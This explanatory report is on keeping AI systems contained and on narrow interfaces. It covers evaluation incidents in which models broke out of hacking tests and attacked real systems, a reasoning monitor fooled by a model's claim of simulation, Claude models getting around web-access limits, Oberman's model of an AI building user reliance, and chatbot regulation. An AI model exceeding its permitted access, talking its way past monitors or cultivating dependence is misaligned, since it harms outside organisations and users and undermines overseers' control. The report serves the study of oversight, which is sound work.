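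Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. In September it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had misread the evidence in ways that let them continue. When Anthropic edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic still believes that none of this would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. Closing the channel would have prevented the harm without anyone first correcting the models' behaviour.

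A containment proof would have been of little use here. A hacking exercise requires an agent that can run commands of its own choosing, so the interface can't be narrow. The open connection also broke the proof's condition that all effects pass through the interface. The escape at OpenAI is more worrying for anyone who relies on isolation, because people had closed that environment and the models found a flaw in it.

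The incidents do support Moon and Varshney's decision to ignore the AI's reasons. Anthropic later tested whether an automated monitor that reads models' reasoning would have caught the attacks. The monitor missed Mythos 5's attack because it accepted the model's argument that the environment was a simulation. A rule blocking all outgoing traffic would have worked regardless of the model's argument.

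An AI can also exceed its limits when testers deliberately give it internet access. The UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 internet access during its hacking tests, as was its normal practice at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended limits in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests.

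Less dramatic cases show how a model can misuse a permitted channel. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models exploiting a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form and getting around access restrictions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says that the known cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins. In some of these less severe cases, the models used outside services to get around limits on their tool for fetching web pages. A proof that the models used only approved tools could still have held, because the tool was approved and the policy didn't account for that use.

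Anthropic then switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring worked, according to Rijo (2026), *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*. Rijo also notes that Anthropic didn't publish the number of incidents or the share of runs affected, so outsiders can't tell how common such behaviour is.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside testers to keep hacking tests offline by default and to check that they are offline before each evaluation. It also asks them to have the model look for ways out of the environment beforehand, under close supervision, and to tell the model plainly not to use the internet instead of telling it that it has no internet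 access.

Checking before each evaluation would probably have caught the open connections of 2026. It wouldn't catch one that appeared later, and the runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work. Anthropic therefore also wants testers to monitor network activity throughout and stop any run that leaves its permitted scope. On its own computing clusters, it blocks all outgoing traffic unless someone has specifically allowed it. This blocks new connections as soon as they appear, even halfway through a run, provided their traffic has to pass through the same barrier.

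## How can people lose control to an AI that only gives advice?

People can lose control to an AI that only gives advice if they gradually stop overruling it. Software can restrict an AI to writing advice, but that doesn't limit how much of the advice people follow.

Oberman gives the example of a driver who starts asking an assistant for directions. The assistant is usually right, so she stops checking. A year later, she follows it turn by turn and can't work out the route alone. She still wants to go to the same places, and the assistant never had to trick her. Oberman turned this story into a mathematical model to find out which safety measures would limit this loss of control.

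### How reliance grows

Reliance, written ε, is the share of a person's behaviour that follows the AI's advice. If ε is 0.2, the driver does what the AI recommends one time in five and otherwise does what she would have done without it. At 0, the AI has no influence on her, and at 1, she always follows its advice, so it is in effect driving the car.

Each round of advice changes her reliance:

ε(t+1) = (1 − δ)ε(t) + η(1 − ε(t))

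- ε(t) is her reliance in round t, and ε(t+1) is her reliance in the next round.
- δ is the share of her reliance that fades in each round.
- η is how strongly the AI's message builds reliance. A flattering or engaging message has a high η, and a plain answer may have an η of zero.
- 1 − ε(t) is the share of her behaviour that doesn't yet follow the advice. Growth slows down as this share shrinks.

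If η is 0.01 and reliance never fades, reliance rises from 0 to 1% after one message, 1.99% after two and about 50% after 69. If reliance also fades, with δ at 0.01, it levels off at 50%, where the amount that fades each round equals the amount the messages add. Oberman calls the equation a caricature and chose it because it is simple enough to prove things about.

### Why an AI might give up approval to gain reliance

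Developers often train chatbots on people's approval of their answers. Oberman assumes that people who already rely on an AI rate the same answer more highly, because they second-guess it less. In each round, his AI can either give its most helpful answer, which builds no reliance, or send a message that builds reliance but is slightly less useful and so earns less approval at the time.

Whether the second message is worth sending depends on three more numbers. The extra approval that full reliance would bring is α, and the approval the AI gives up by sending the less useful message is c. The AI's patience is γ, the value it now places on one unit of approval in the next round. If γ is 0.95, approval fourteen rounds away counts for about half as much as approval now.

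In Oberman's worked example, α = 1, c = 0.1, η = 0.01 and δ = 0. The first reliance-building message carries a penalty of 0.1 and raises reliance by 0.01, which adds 0.01 of approval in every later round. If the AI valued later approval as much as present approval, it would make up the penalty in ten rounds. An AI that discounts later approval needs longer. Over infinitely many rounds, the extra approval is worth 0.01 × γ/(1 − γ), which equals 0.1 when γ is about 0.909. An AI with a lower γ never builds reliance.

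At a γ of 0.95, the first message earns the AI 0.19 in total, nearly twice the 0.1 it loses by sending it. Later messages earn less, because less of the user's behaviour is left to influence. When reliance is at ε, another message earns 0.19 × (1 − ε), which drops below 0.1 once ε reaches about 0.47. The AI reaches that point after 64 messages and gives only its most helpful answers from then on. An inspector who arrived then would see only those answers, although nearly half of the user's behaviour would already follow the AI's advice.

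The AI also needs enough time to make up for what it loses by sending a message. Suppose every session ends with a reset that returns reliance to zero. In a fifteen-round session, the first message can earn extra approval in fourteen later rounds, but the total gain of 0.097 is just less than the loss. A sixteenth round raises the gain to 0.102, which is more than the loss. The threshold from Oberman's formula is about 15.6 rounds. The table extends the same calculation to longer sessions.

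| Rounds before a reset | Reliance-building messages sent | Reliance at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0% |
| 16 | 1 | 1% |
| 30 | 12 | 11% |
| 60 | 34 | 29% |
| No reset | 64 | 47% |

The AI's best policy changes at sixteen rounds, but the harm at that point is tiny. The threshold also depends heavily on η. If each message built ten times as much reliance, with everything else the same, the AI would do better by building reliance even in three-round sessions. Nobody has measured η for a real chatbot, so lawmakers shouldn't use fifteen rounds as a limit on session length.

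### What the user loses

Oberman measures a person's power by what they can still guarantee for themselves, whatever the AI advises. In his example, in each round the user chooses between a hard task they value at 1 and an easy one they value at 0. Without the AI, they would always choose the hard one. If the AI always recommends the easy one, a user with a reliance of 0.47 gets an average of 0.53 per round instead of 1.

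A kind AI would recommend the hard task, so the user would lose nothing in practice. Oberman still counts this as a loss of control, because the user couldn't resist if the AI stopped being kind. By that standard, people also lose control to their doctors. That description is reasonable, but patients can get a second opinion, and most consult a doctor far less often than forty times a day.

Even a little reliance can cause a large loss if decisions have lasting effects, because one bad round can make every later round worse. Oberman proves that the loss is at most ε/(1 − γ)², where ε is the user's reliance and γ measures how much later rounds matter to the user. The largest possible loss is 1/(1 − γ). With a γ of 0.9 and a reliance of 5%, the bound is 5 out of a possible 10.

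### Why one check at deployment isn't enough

A company might test its AI before release, find that people hardly rely on it and conclude that its advice can't do much harm. Oberman considers a check of this kind, which certifies users' reliance at the start and then allows any message that shifts a user's behaviour by no more than their current reliance.

Every message satisfies the rule, but the rule's limit rises with how often the driver follows the assistant. If she follows it 5% of the time, no message can change what she does more than 5% of the time. If she later follows it 60% of the time, the rule allows a shift of 60%. Oberman proves that, for any starting level of reliance and any loss of control short of total, a long enough relationship can lead to a greater loss while every message still satisfies the rule.

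A stricter limit on each message wouldn't solve this, because a message can build reliance without changing what the user does next. The assistant could recommend the route the driver had already chosen and praise her sense of direction. A test comparing her route with and without the message would show no difference.

The proof covers a one-time check. It doesn't rule out measuring people's reliance every month and stepping in when it rises, which Oberman leaves outside his analysis.

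### What caps and resets can do

A cap is an outside limit on reliance that the conversation can't change. For example, a clinic could let its doctors see the AI's advice on only one case in ten, chosen at random. The AI couldn't directly influence the other nine, however persuasive it was.

A cap limits how much control people can lose from then on. In the example with the two tasks, a cap of 5% means the user loses at most 5% of the value in each round. The general guarantee is much weaker: with a γ of 0.95, the user could lose up to a fifth of everything they could have had under a cap of 1%, and a cap of 5% guarantees nothing. A cap also leaves the AI with a reason to build reliance up to the limit.

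A reset instead changes the AI's incentive to build reliance. If sessions end before a reliance-building message has regained the approval it lost the AI, an AI that wants approval has no reason to send one. A misaligned AI that wanted influence for some other purpose could still send such messages. In a fifteen-round session, it could raise a user's reliance from zero to about 13%, or from 50% to 57%.

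Neither measure undoes harm the AI has already caused. Oberman shows this with a user who can enter a bad situation that they can never leave. Suppose an AI advises someone in every round to take an irreversible step, such as signing away their house, and a cap holds their reliance at 5%. The chance that they have signed passes one half after fourteen rounds and reaches 99% after about ninety. Wiping the AI's memory afterwards doesn't return the house. Oberman concludes that people should install these limits when they deploy an AI, before any harm has built up.

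A cap blocks good advice along with bad, and after a reset the user has to explain everything again.

### Does reliance really start low and grow?

Oberman used no data from people, so the model shows what would follow if people behaved as he assumed. The available experiments support some of his assumptions and contradict others.

People seem to rely on AI heavily from the start. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability and then discuss five of them with an AI. In the first four conversations, the AI argued for the right answer all four times with some students and for the wrong answer all four times with others. In the last conversation, it argued against an answer the student had got right. Students were, on average, 95% sure of that answer.

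| What students learned after each conversation | Persuaded by an AI that had been right | Persuaded by an AI that had been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 67% | 21% |
| Nothing | 38% | 48% |

The difference in the bottom row could easily be due to chance. Without feedback, four conversations with an AI that was always wrong didn't make students more careful. Trust generally began high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes, although Jones and colleagues had expected it to build slowly.

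This is a problem for a check at deployment, because a company can't assume that reliance starts near zero. It also reveals a gap in the equation, which makes reliance depend on how engaging a message is but not on how good the advice was. Oberman left out quality on purpose, so that his guarantees would hold for the worst advice. But feedback about quality clearly matters to how much people rely on advice. A driver finds out about a wrong turn within minutes, whereas someone who takes career advice may never learn how the alternative would have gone. The model probably fits career advice better than driving directions.

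Reliance can still grow where people don't see the AI fail. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), people answered questions about videos over three rounds. By the third round, 15% more of them asked the AI directly when the video was short, and 17% more when it was long. Fewer watched the part that contained the answer. Three rounds is a very short period of use, and skipping a long video is sensible if the AI is accurate. But nobody had designed the AI to build this habit, so ε can grow even if the AI isn't trying to increase it.

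### Do people approve of an AI they rely on?

The AI in the model builds reliance only because reliance raises approval. The best evidence on this comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which searched 1.5 million real conversations with Claude for ones that might distort a user's beliefs or lead them to hand over personal judgments and decisions. Some users, for instance, asked Claude to write their romantic messages in full and seemed to send them word for word. Severe cases of any one kind turned up in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

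In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of this sort got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. That fits Oberman's assumption, but it doesn't show that an individual user's approval rises as they rely more on the AI. People who rate chatbot conversations may also differ from other users.

Oberman assumed that an AI loses some approval at first when it sends messages that build reliance. The ratings suggest a worse possibility, that people like these messages straight away. The AI would then have no lost approval to win back, so it would have a reason to send them even in a very short session, and a reset would not remove any of that incentive.

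More reassuringly, the way chatbots are trained gives a reason to doubt the assumption about patience. Sharma and colleagues point out that most human preference data used to train chatbots records what people like in the short term. This training doesn't directly reward a chatbot for approval it will get next month. But a company could accidentally create that reward by keeping whichever version had the most loyal users.

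### What happened over three weeks

The closest thing to a test of the model is a trial reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026). Participants discussed personal problems with a chatbot about every other day for three weeks. The researchers randomly gave them a flattering chatbot that agreed with them, a contrary one that challenged them or a balanced one that did neither.

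*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) later analysed 95,405 messages from 1,015 of the participants. It counted requests for a personal judgment or decision, such as "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" It didn't count questions about which factors might make the criticism fair, because the user would still have to decide.

Such requests made up 5.4% of messages to the flattering chatbot and 5.5% to the contrary one, compared with 4.4% to the balanced one. So the chatbot's behaviour affected how often people asked it to judge for them. If flattery builds reliance round by round, as in Oberman's equation, the requests should also have risen faster with the flattering chatbot over the three weeks. They rose significantly in that group, but a direct comparison showed no sign that they rose faster than in the others.

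The contrary chatbot's result also suggests that flattery alone doesn't explain why people defer to chatbots. People seem to ask for more verdicts from a chatbot that takes sides, whichever side it takes. Removing compliments from an AI's answers may therefore do little to stop people from deferring to it.

This is only weak evidence against the model. Cheng and colleagues measured what people asked for, not whether they followed the answers, and ε is about what people do. Participants also had to choose from a list of topics and had only twelve conversations, while Oberman's driver took a year.

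The trial is also relevant to resets. The chatbots kept no memory between conversations, yet people who used the flattering or the balanced one felt slightly more understood by it as the weeks went on. Users still remember their conversations after the AI's memory is wiped. Feeling understood isn't the same as following advice, and the other feelings that Ibrahim and colleagues recorded after each session stayed flat or fell slightly. But a reset in Oberman's worked example returns reliance to zero, which a memory wipe alone probably won't do. The user might also need time away from the AI for the habit to fade.

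Longer records do show people handing over more of their personal decisions. Cheng and colleagues got 52 people to share an analysis of their chat histories, which covered more than 140,000 messages and went back as far as December 2022. Among each person's messages about personal matters, the odds that a message asked for a judgment or decision rose by about 40% a year, though such requests didn't clearly increase as a share of all messages. Chatbots improved a lot over those years, so people may have had good reason to ask them for more.

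Only 12 of the 52 people correctly named their most common kind of personal request to AI. After seeing the results, one wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!" This supports Oberman's claim that people don't feel the loss as it happens, and it means asking users how much they rely on an AI is a poor way to enforce a cap.

### Plans, wants and skills

In the model, people either do what the AI recommends or do what they would have done without it. But a driver told to "turn left" might guess that there is a traffic jam ahead and choose a third route. Oberman shows that someone who can use advice this way can guarantee at least as much as the person in his model, so he may overstate how much control attentive users lose. The advantage disappears at a reliance of 1, when people never act on their own plans.

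Oberman also assumes that people's wants stay fixed. But an AI could change what a user wants while leaving them completely free to choose. A driver who comes to see walking as a waste of time will drive everywhere without being told to. A cap on obedience wouldn't prevent this, since she is doing what she now wants. At least for political opinions, the change may be slow, because eight weeks of secret persuasion about basic income had hardly any effect. Nobody has run a similar test on what people want from their own lives.

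The model's most serious omission is lost skill. Oberman's driver can't find the route alone after a year, but in the equations her ability never declines. If her reliance fell back to zero, she would find her way as well as before. Real people get out of practice, and neither a cap on reliance nor a reset restores a lost skill. Oberman acknowledges this and leaves skill for later work.

Losing a skill doesn't always mean losing control. Sharma and colleagues mention sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have satellite navigation. They can still decide where to go. The loss matters when people need the skill to understand what is happening or to act on their own values. An operator who can no longer tell whether an AI's safety report is sound has lost such a skill, though they are still nominally in charge.

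There is little evidence on how quickly people who rely on an AI's advice lose the ability to reason without it. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) points out that studies of repeated AI use mostly measure whether people rely on the AI appropriately, not whether they can still reason well without it. A radiologist who always follows an excellent AI would do very well in such a study, and researchers would have to switch the AI off to find out how well she reasons alone. Decline isn't inevitable, though. Some chess players who used AI feedback improved and others stagnated, depending on how they chose to use it.

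### Checking the conversation as it goes

Oberman's argument is one version of a more general point, that nobody can judge an AI's answers without considering what people do with them. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) gives the example of a child who asks a chatbot for help preparing food. The chatbot tells the child to get a bowl, and a few messages later the child puts a metal one in the microwave. A filter that looked for dangerous sentences would find none. To prevent the accident, the chatbot needed to anticipate the microwave when it first mentioned the bowl, and ask for one that was microwave-safe.

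Engineers have long dealt with this problem in vehicles. A car speeding up towards stationary traffic may soon reach a point where braking can't prevent a crash. A safety filter leaves the normal driving program in control as long as an emergency manoeuvre would still work after the program's next action. Otherwise, the filter replaces that action. Bajcsy and Fisac propose the same arrangement for chatbots. Before the chatbot sends each message, the filter would predict how the user might respond over the rest of the conversation and change the message if some likely response led to disaster.

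They prove that such a filter keeps the conversation safe if it starts in a safe state, the filter's predictions are accurate and the user behaves within the range that the designers allowed for. These conditions are hard to meet. Engineers can calculate a car's braking distance, but nobody has equations for what a child will do with a bowl. The guarantee also covers only the kinds of harm that the AI can recognise. When Bajcsy and Fisac wrote, engineers had built these filters only for physical machines.

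A running check of this sort could avoid the flaw in a one-time check because it would reassess the user's situation before every message. Designers could even treat heavy reliance as a harm to avoid, but they would first have to decide how much is too much. This would be difficult because the harm may not happen at a definite moment, as a collision does. Oberman's driver, for example, gradually lost the ability to find her own way.

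## What does a narrow interface cost, and where are such limits accepted today?

A narrow interface prevents people from using an AI for tasks that need the channels it closes. An AI that can only answer "yes", "no" or "undetermined" can't write a letter or repair a program, and one without internet access can't look up this morning's share prices. People still accept tight limits in some settings, mainly where a program can check the AI's work or where the users are children.

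The lost uses also matter for safety, because a restriction protects nobody once people abandon it. Suppose one hospital's AI can only recommend a scan, while another hospital's AI can also book it. If patients and doctors prefer the second hospital, the first has a reason to let its AI book scans too, even if its managers think the restriction is wise.

### Why tools tend to become agents

The best-known version of this objection is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay that the pseudonymous writer Gwern first published in 2016. A tool AI supplies information and leaves every action to people, while an agent AI takes actions itself. Gwern argues that agents will replace tools because they are worth more money and will be more intelligent.

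The argument about money is that people are slow, so keeping somebody in charge of approving an AI's work costs more as the AI gets better. Suppose an AI takes ten hours to do a job and a person takes one hour to approve the result. Removing the person would save only 9% of the total time. If the AI becomes a hundred times faster, the job takes 1.1 hours, and the person accounts for 91% of it. Removing the person would then cut the job to six minutes, while no further improvement in the AI could get it below an hour.

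The person may also stop contributing anything. Gwern gives the example of a form of chess where each player is a human with a computer. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, the human picked from moves the computer suggested. By about 2007, teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

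As for intelligence, an agent can do anything a tool can, since it can always choose just to talk, and it can also take actions that improve its answers. If somebody asks why a program crashes, a tool has to work it out from the code, while an agent can run the program and watch what happens. An agent can also decide which experiment to do next or which document to look up.

Good advice can lead people to widen the interface. *Tools want to become agents* gives the hypothetical case of somebody asking an AI for the best plan that uses the resources they have. The AI is one of those resources and may be better at the work than anybody they could hire, so the best plan may be to let it do the job. The advice could be honest, which would make it harder to refuse.

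### How well the prediction fits 2026

Gwern's prediction about products has turned out largely right. The leading companies now sell agents that run code, browse the web and buy things. Companies opened these channels deliberately, without an AI having to persuade them. Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, another online supplement to their book, that companies build agents because it makes business sense and users want them.

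Gwern conceded that regulation and the fear of rare disasters might slow or stop the adoption of agents. Both have had some effect. Anthropic switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations after its models misused it, although the limit did not apply to the products it sells. Companies have also restricted what children can do with chatbots, under pressure from courts and lawmakers.

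An AI can work as an agent internally and still have very little contact with the outside world, which weakens the argument about intelligence as an objection to narrow interfaces. In 2026, Anthropic used an internal model to translate the famously long proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. SiliconANGLE reports that the model ran several dozen agents, which wrote 6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and proved at least 29,500 intermediate theorems. The job took 11 days, although mathematicians had expected it to take several years. A first attempt failed, and the breakthrough came when Anthropic gave the model a tool for choosing its next step.

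This supports Gwern's view that tools and freedom of action make an AI more capable. But the agents' actions were steps in a proof, which didn't require them to email anyone or persuade a reader. In principle, they could have done all the work on isolated computers and sent out a single file. A narrow interface limits an AI much more in jobs such as booking scans, where the purpose is to act in the world.

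### What people lose when an AI can't explain itself

Short answers also have a drawback for safety, because they make an AI's mistakes harder to find. Suppose an AI reviews bridge designs and may answer only "safe" or "unsafe". An engineer who doubts its approval of a design has to repeat the whole analysis to find out who is right. If the AI could list its calculations, she might notice within a minute that it had used the wrong wind speed.

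An explanation can also expose a misunderstanding. The AI might have assumed that only cars would use the bridge, in which case "safe" was correct for cars but didn't answer the question the engineer meant to ask. A one-word answer gives the engineer no hint of this. A one-word answer also helps a misaligned AI, because the engineer can't distinguish a deliberately wrong "safe" from an honest one.

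Even a full page of explanation can hide an error, though. Gwern relays Armstrong's warning that an AI's summary of a plan may leave out the one drawback people would have cared about.

Letting the AI explain its answers also gives it more room to persuade, as the headline experiment by Danry and colleagues showed. An explanation helps readers who can tell good reasoning from bad, but it may harm those who can't. For most subjects, designers have to weigh this benefit against the risk. In mathematics and some kinds of programming, they can largely avoid the tradeoff by having a program check the explanation instead of a person.

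### How a proof can be accepted without trusting its author

Mathematicians had a version of this problem long before AI, because no one can personally check every result they rely on. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck" and describes how Lean relieves it. Lean, a programming language dating from 2013, lets people write a mathematical claim and its proof so precisely that a computer can check every step. Mathematicians can then build on the work of people they have never met, and on the work of an AI in the same way.

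Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. A number is even if it is twice some whole number, so the precise version reads:

If a = 2m and b = 2n for some whole numbers m and n, then a + b = 2k for some whole number k.

A proof that 2m + 2n is even has to supply a whole number k and show that 2m + 2n = 2k. An AI might supply k = m + n and then use the rule that 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). The kernel, a small program at the centre of Lean, checks each step against a fixed set of logical rules and accepts the proof. If the AI had supplied k = m × n, no rule would justify the last step, and the kernel would reject the proof. The result doesn't depend on how the AI found its answer, how confident it sounds or what it is trying to achieve.

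The same procedure works for a proof of a million lines, because the operators have to read only the claim and the kernel's verdict. They could delete the proof without looking at it and still know that the claim is true. They would then learn from each attempt only whether the AI had found a valid proof, even if it had filled the file with flattery or threats.

People still have to trust the kernel, so its designers keep it small. As Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, points out in *Lean* (2026), users can also export a proof and have an independent program check it. This is especially useful when the proof's author may be hostile. A Lean file is a computer program, so it can run commands on the machine that processes it, and its author can quietly add an assumption that makes the claim trivial to prove. Careful operators would process the file on an isolated machine, check the exported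 proof elsewhere and inspect the list of assumptions it uses.

### How much of this work AI systems already do

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Xena Project, a group that promotes Lean among mathematicians, reports in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45% of them came with code that a computer can check. People can accept the proofs in those roughly 325 papers without trusting the model. Somebody has to follow the argument in the other 400 or so, even though mathematics is the subject that suits this method best. The share that computers can check will probably rise, since AI has made it much faster to put proofs into checkable form.

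Software is the other promising area. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic describes how it and its partner Theorem had Claude write checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries (code that other programmers reuse). In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs it found. This kind of work used to take people years, and proving the core of one operating system, seL4, took 20 person-years. These results matter to far more people than most theorems do, because other software depends on the libraries.

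In practice, people usually ask for an explanation as well. When OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems in August 2026, each came with a Lean proof and a walkthrough of the model's reasoning, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*. The walkthroughs are free prose, so anyone who reads them gives up some of the protection a proof alone would allow. It is understandable that people want them, because a proof that nobody reads can show that a claim is true without teaching anyone why.

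At the startup Axiom, the AI writes the proof, a separate program checks it, and human mathematicians then write the explanation, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). This is closer to a narrow interface, but the mathematicians have to study the AI's proof to explain it. The time they spend is the slow step that Gwern expects competition to remove.

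### Did the AI prove the right statement?

A checker can't verify that the statement the AI proved is the one people care about. Suppose a company wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, and asks for a proof that the output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list would pass, since an empty list has nothing out of order. The company would also need to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input. Moon and Varshney ran into this problem when a model wrote an empty safety rule that passed every check.

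The danger is greater if the AI writes the statement as well as the proof. Axiom's researchers give their system a problem in ordinary language, and it translates the problem into Lean before solving it. The checker verifies the solution but not the translation. An AI could therefore get credit for solving a hard problem by translating it into an easier one that looks similar. People who don't trust the AI should write the formal statement themselves, or at least read it closely. This is usually much less work than reading the proof.

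People may read too much into even an honest and correct statement. One result from Anthropic and Theorem guarantees that certain test programs, built from a library for a type of computer chip called RISC-V, can't crash with a memory error. But the guarantee covers only programs that do one thing at a time, and only inputs up to a set size, so someone who heard that Claude had "proved the library secure" would be misled.

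The assumptions need checking too, because a code can be broken despite a flawless proof if an assumption about the attacker is false. The software company Succinct used Claude to put the main theorems from thirty pages of new cryptography into Lean. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes the result as strong evidence that the theorems follow from their stated assumptions, but no substitute for peer review.

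Within these limits, the reply to Gwern is good. A company that wants proofs loses very little by accepting only checked ones, and its competitors gain little by accepting unchecked ones. But most of what people ask AI for can't be checked with proofs. Nobody can write a formal statement of what makes a good treatment plan or a fair employment contract, so people have to test such answers in other ways.

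### Limits on chatbots in practice

Ordinary chatbots have no such checker, but companies and governments have started to limit some of them. In the four best-known examples, they restrict quite different things.

| Limit | What it narrows | Who enforces it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI's rule for under-18s | Who may chat freely | The company | In place since November 2025, while the company is being sold |
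| California's SB 243 | Some content for children, and slightly the time they spend | Injured users, through lawsuits | In force since January 2026, with stricter rules for children to follow |
| China's rules on human-like AI | Time, and emotional relationships | The Cyberspace Administration of China | Draft published in December 2025 |
| The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation | Persuasive techniques | Mainly national authorities | In force since February 2025 |

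#### Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk with invented characters. In October 2025, it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would first limit their chats to two hours a day and then reduce the time further. Teenagers could still make videos and stories with the characters. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, gives 25 November as the date the restriction began.

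This limit is severe because it removes the product's main function. Its effectiveness also depends on how well the company can tell who is a child. More than 2.1 million of the company's 21.6 million American accounts had a declared age under 18 by March 2025, and a group of state attorneys general told a court in October 2026 that the company had probably recorded many other children as adults. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports their complaints that children can get around the restriction and that it doesn't cover a feature called Stories. The restriction is also voluntary, so the company or a buyer could drop it at any time.

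That last complaint mattered because the company had filed for bankruptcy two days earlier. The bankruptcy is poor evidence that a chatbot company can't survive if it restricts its users. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". According to *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026), the company also told the court that its business would have been unsustainable even without its legal costs. It spent a lot on running the chatbot and earned little from it.

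The states asked that any buyer accept nine conditions, including limits on children's open-ended chats. A template for the sale contract contained none of them (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). The company has since chosen a buyer, Smirks and Pangs, which bid more than $32 million. No accounts belonging to under-18s will transfer to it, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The buyer has promised to maintain high safety standards, but the announcement doesn't mention the limit on open-ended chat. A court will consider the sale on 7 and 8 December. No good public evidence shows whether the limit has made teenagers safer or sent them to other chatbots.

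#### California

California's SB 243 covers companion chatbots, meaning systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. Operators must tell users who might otherwise be misled that they are talking to an AI, and must have a procedure for conversations about suicide. If an operator knows that a user is a child, it must also suggest a break every three hours and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit content. People harmed by a violation can sue.

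These rules narrow the interface very little. A reminder doesn't end the session, and someone who sends a message every two minutes will send 90 between reminders. Telling people they are talking to a machine may not change much either. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that people may respond to fluent language as though a mind had produced it, even when they know a computer did. The law's effect is hard to judge so far. From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, but these figures won't show whether anybody was better off.

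A newer law, SB 1119, goes much further. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2026. It replaces the earlier rules for children, and most of its requirements start in July 2027. Eichen and Leong (2026) report in *Adam's Law* that operators that admit children must switch off the chatbot's lasting memory by default. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law also sets time limits for children. Of these rules, this law comes closest to the resets in Oberman's model.

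The new law requires operators either to determine every user's age or to protect everyone as if they were a child. For apps, the phone's operating system will pass on the user's age bracket. On websites, operators may have to estimate age from a face or check an identity document, because regulators propose not to accept the age a user states. These requirements make the limit harder to avoid, but adults lose some privacy.

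Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, objects that blanket bans and age checks cut children off from useful tools without protecting them well. He prefers better parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. His objection is stronger against a ban like Character.AI's than against SB 1119, which still lets a child ask a chatbot for help with homework.

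OpenAI supported SB 1119 even though companies can compete by removing limits. The law binds every company in California, so obeying it puts none of them at a disadvantage. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today* that OpenAI had also begun moving young users to a stricter version of ChatGPT in August. The law may therefore have required fewer changes from OpenAI than from a rival without such a version.

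#### China and the European Union

China's internet regulator proposed rules in December 2025 for AI services that imitate human personality and form emotional bonds with users. Under the draft, a provider would have to prompt users to pause after two hours of continuous use, get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a child, and have a person take over a conversation if a user talked explicitly about suicide. Providers also couldn't make it a design goal to replace people's social lives, control their psychology or make them dependent. The final text may differ. The rule about design goals addresses Oberman's worry about growing reliance more directly than any time limit, but it doesn't cover dependence that nobody intended.

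The EU's AI Act, which covers adults as well as children, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

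This ban restricts how an AI persuades, but not how much it may write, for how long or to whom. In experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, manipulative tactics added little to the AI's effect on beliefs, so a company could obey the ban completely and still offer an extremely persuasive AI. Violations would also be difficult to prove, because someone would have to show what the user would otherwise have decided.

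### Do these rules protect against a misaligned AI?

These rules for children protect people against a misaligned AI only by accident, and mostly in conversations that matter to the children but would do little to help the AI gain power. An AI seeking power would gain more by influencing an engineer who can change its permissions, or an official who decides whether to shut it down, than by influencing a lonely fourteen-year-old. The engineer and the official are adults, so the rules wouldn't restrict the AI's conversations with them.

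The EU's ban is more relevant because it covers everyone and doesn't depend on what the company intended. It applies if an AI's techniques have the effect of distorting behaviour, even if nobody told the AI to manipulate people. But a fine comes after the harm. A developer that fears one may test its AI more carefully, which helps if the tests can detect manipulation. The fine wouldn't stop an AI that had already gained control of important systems.

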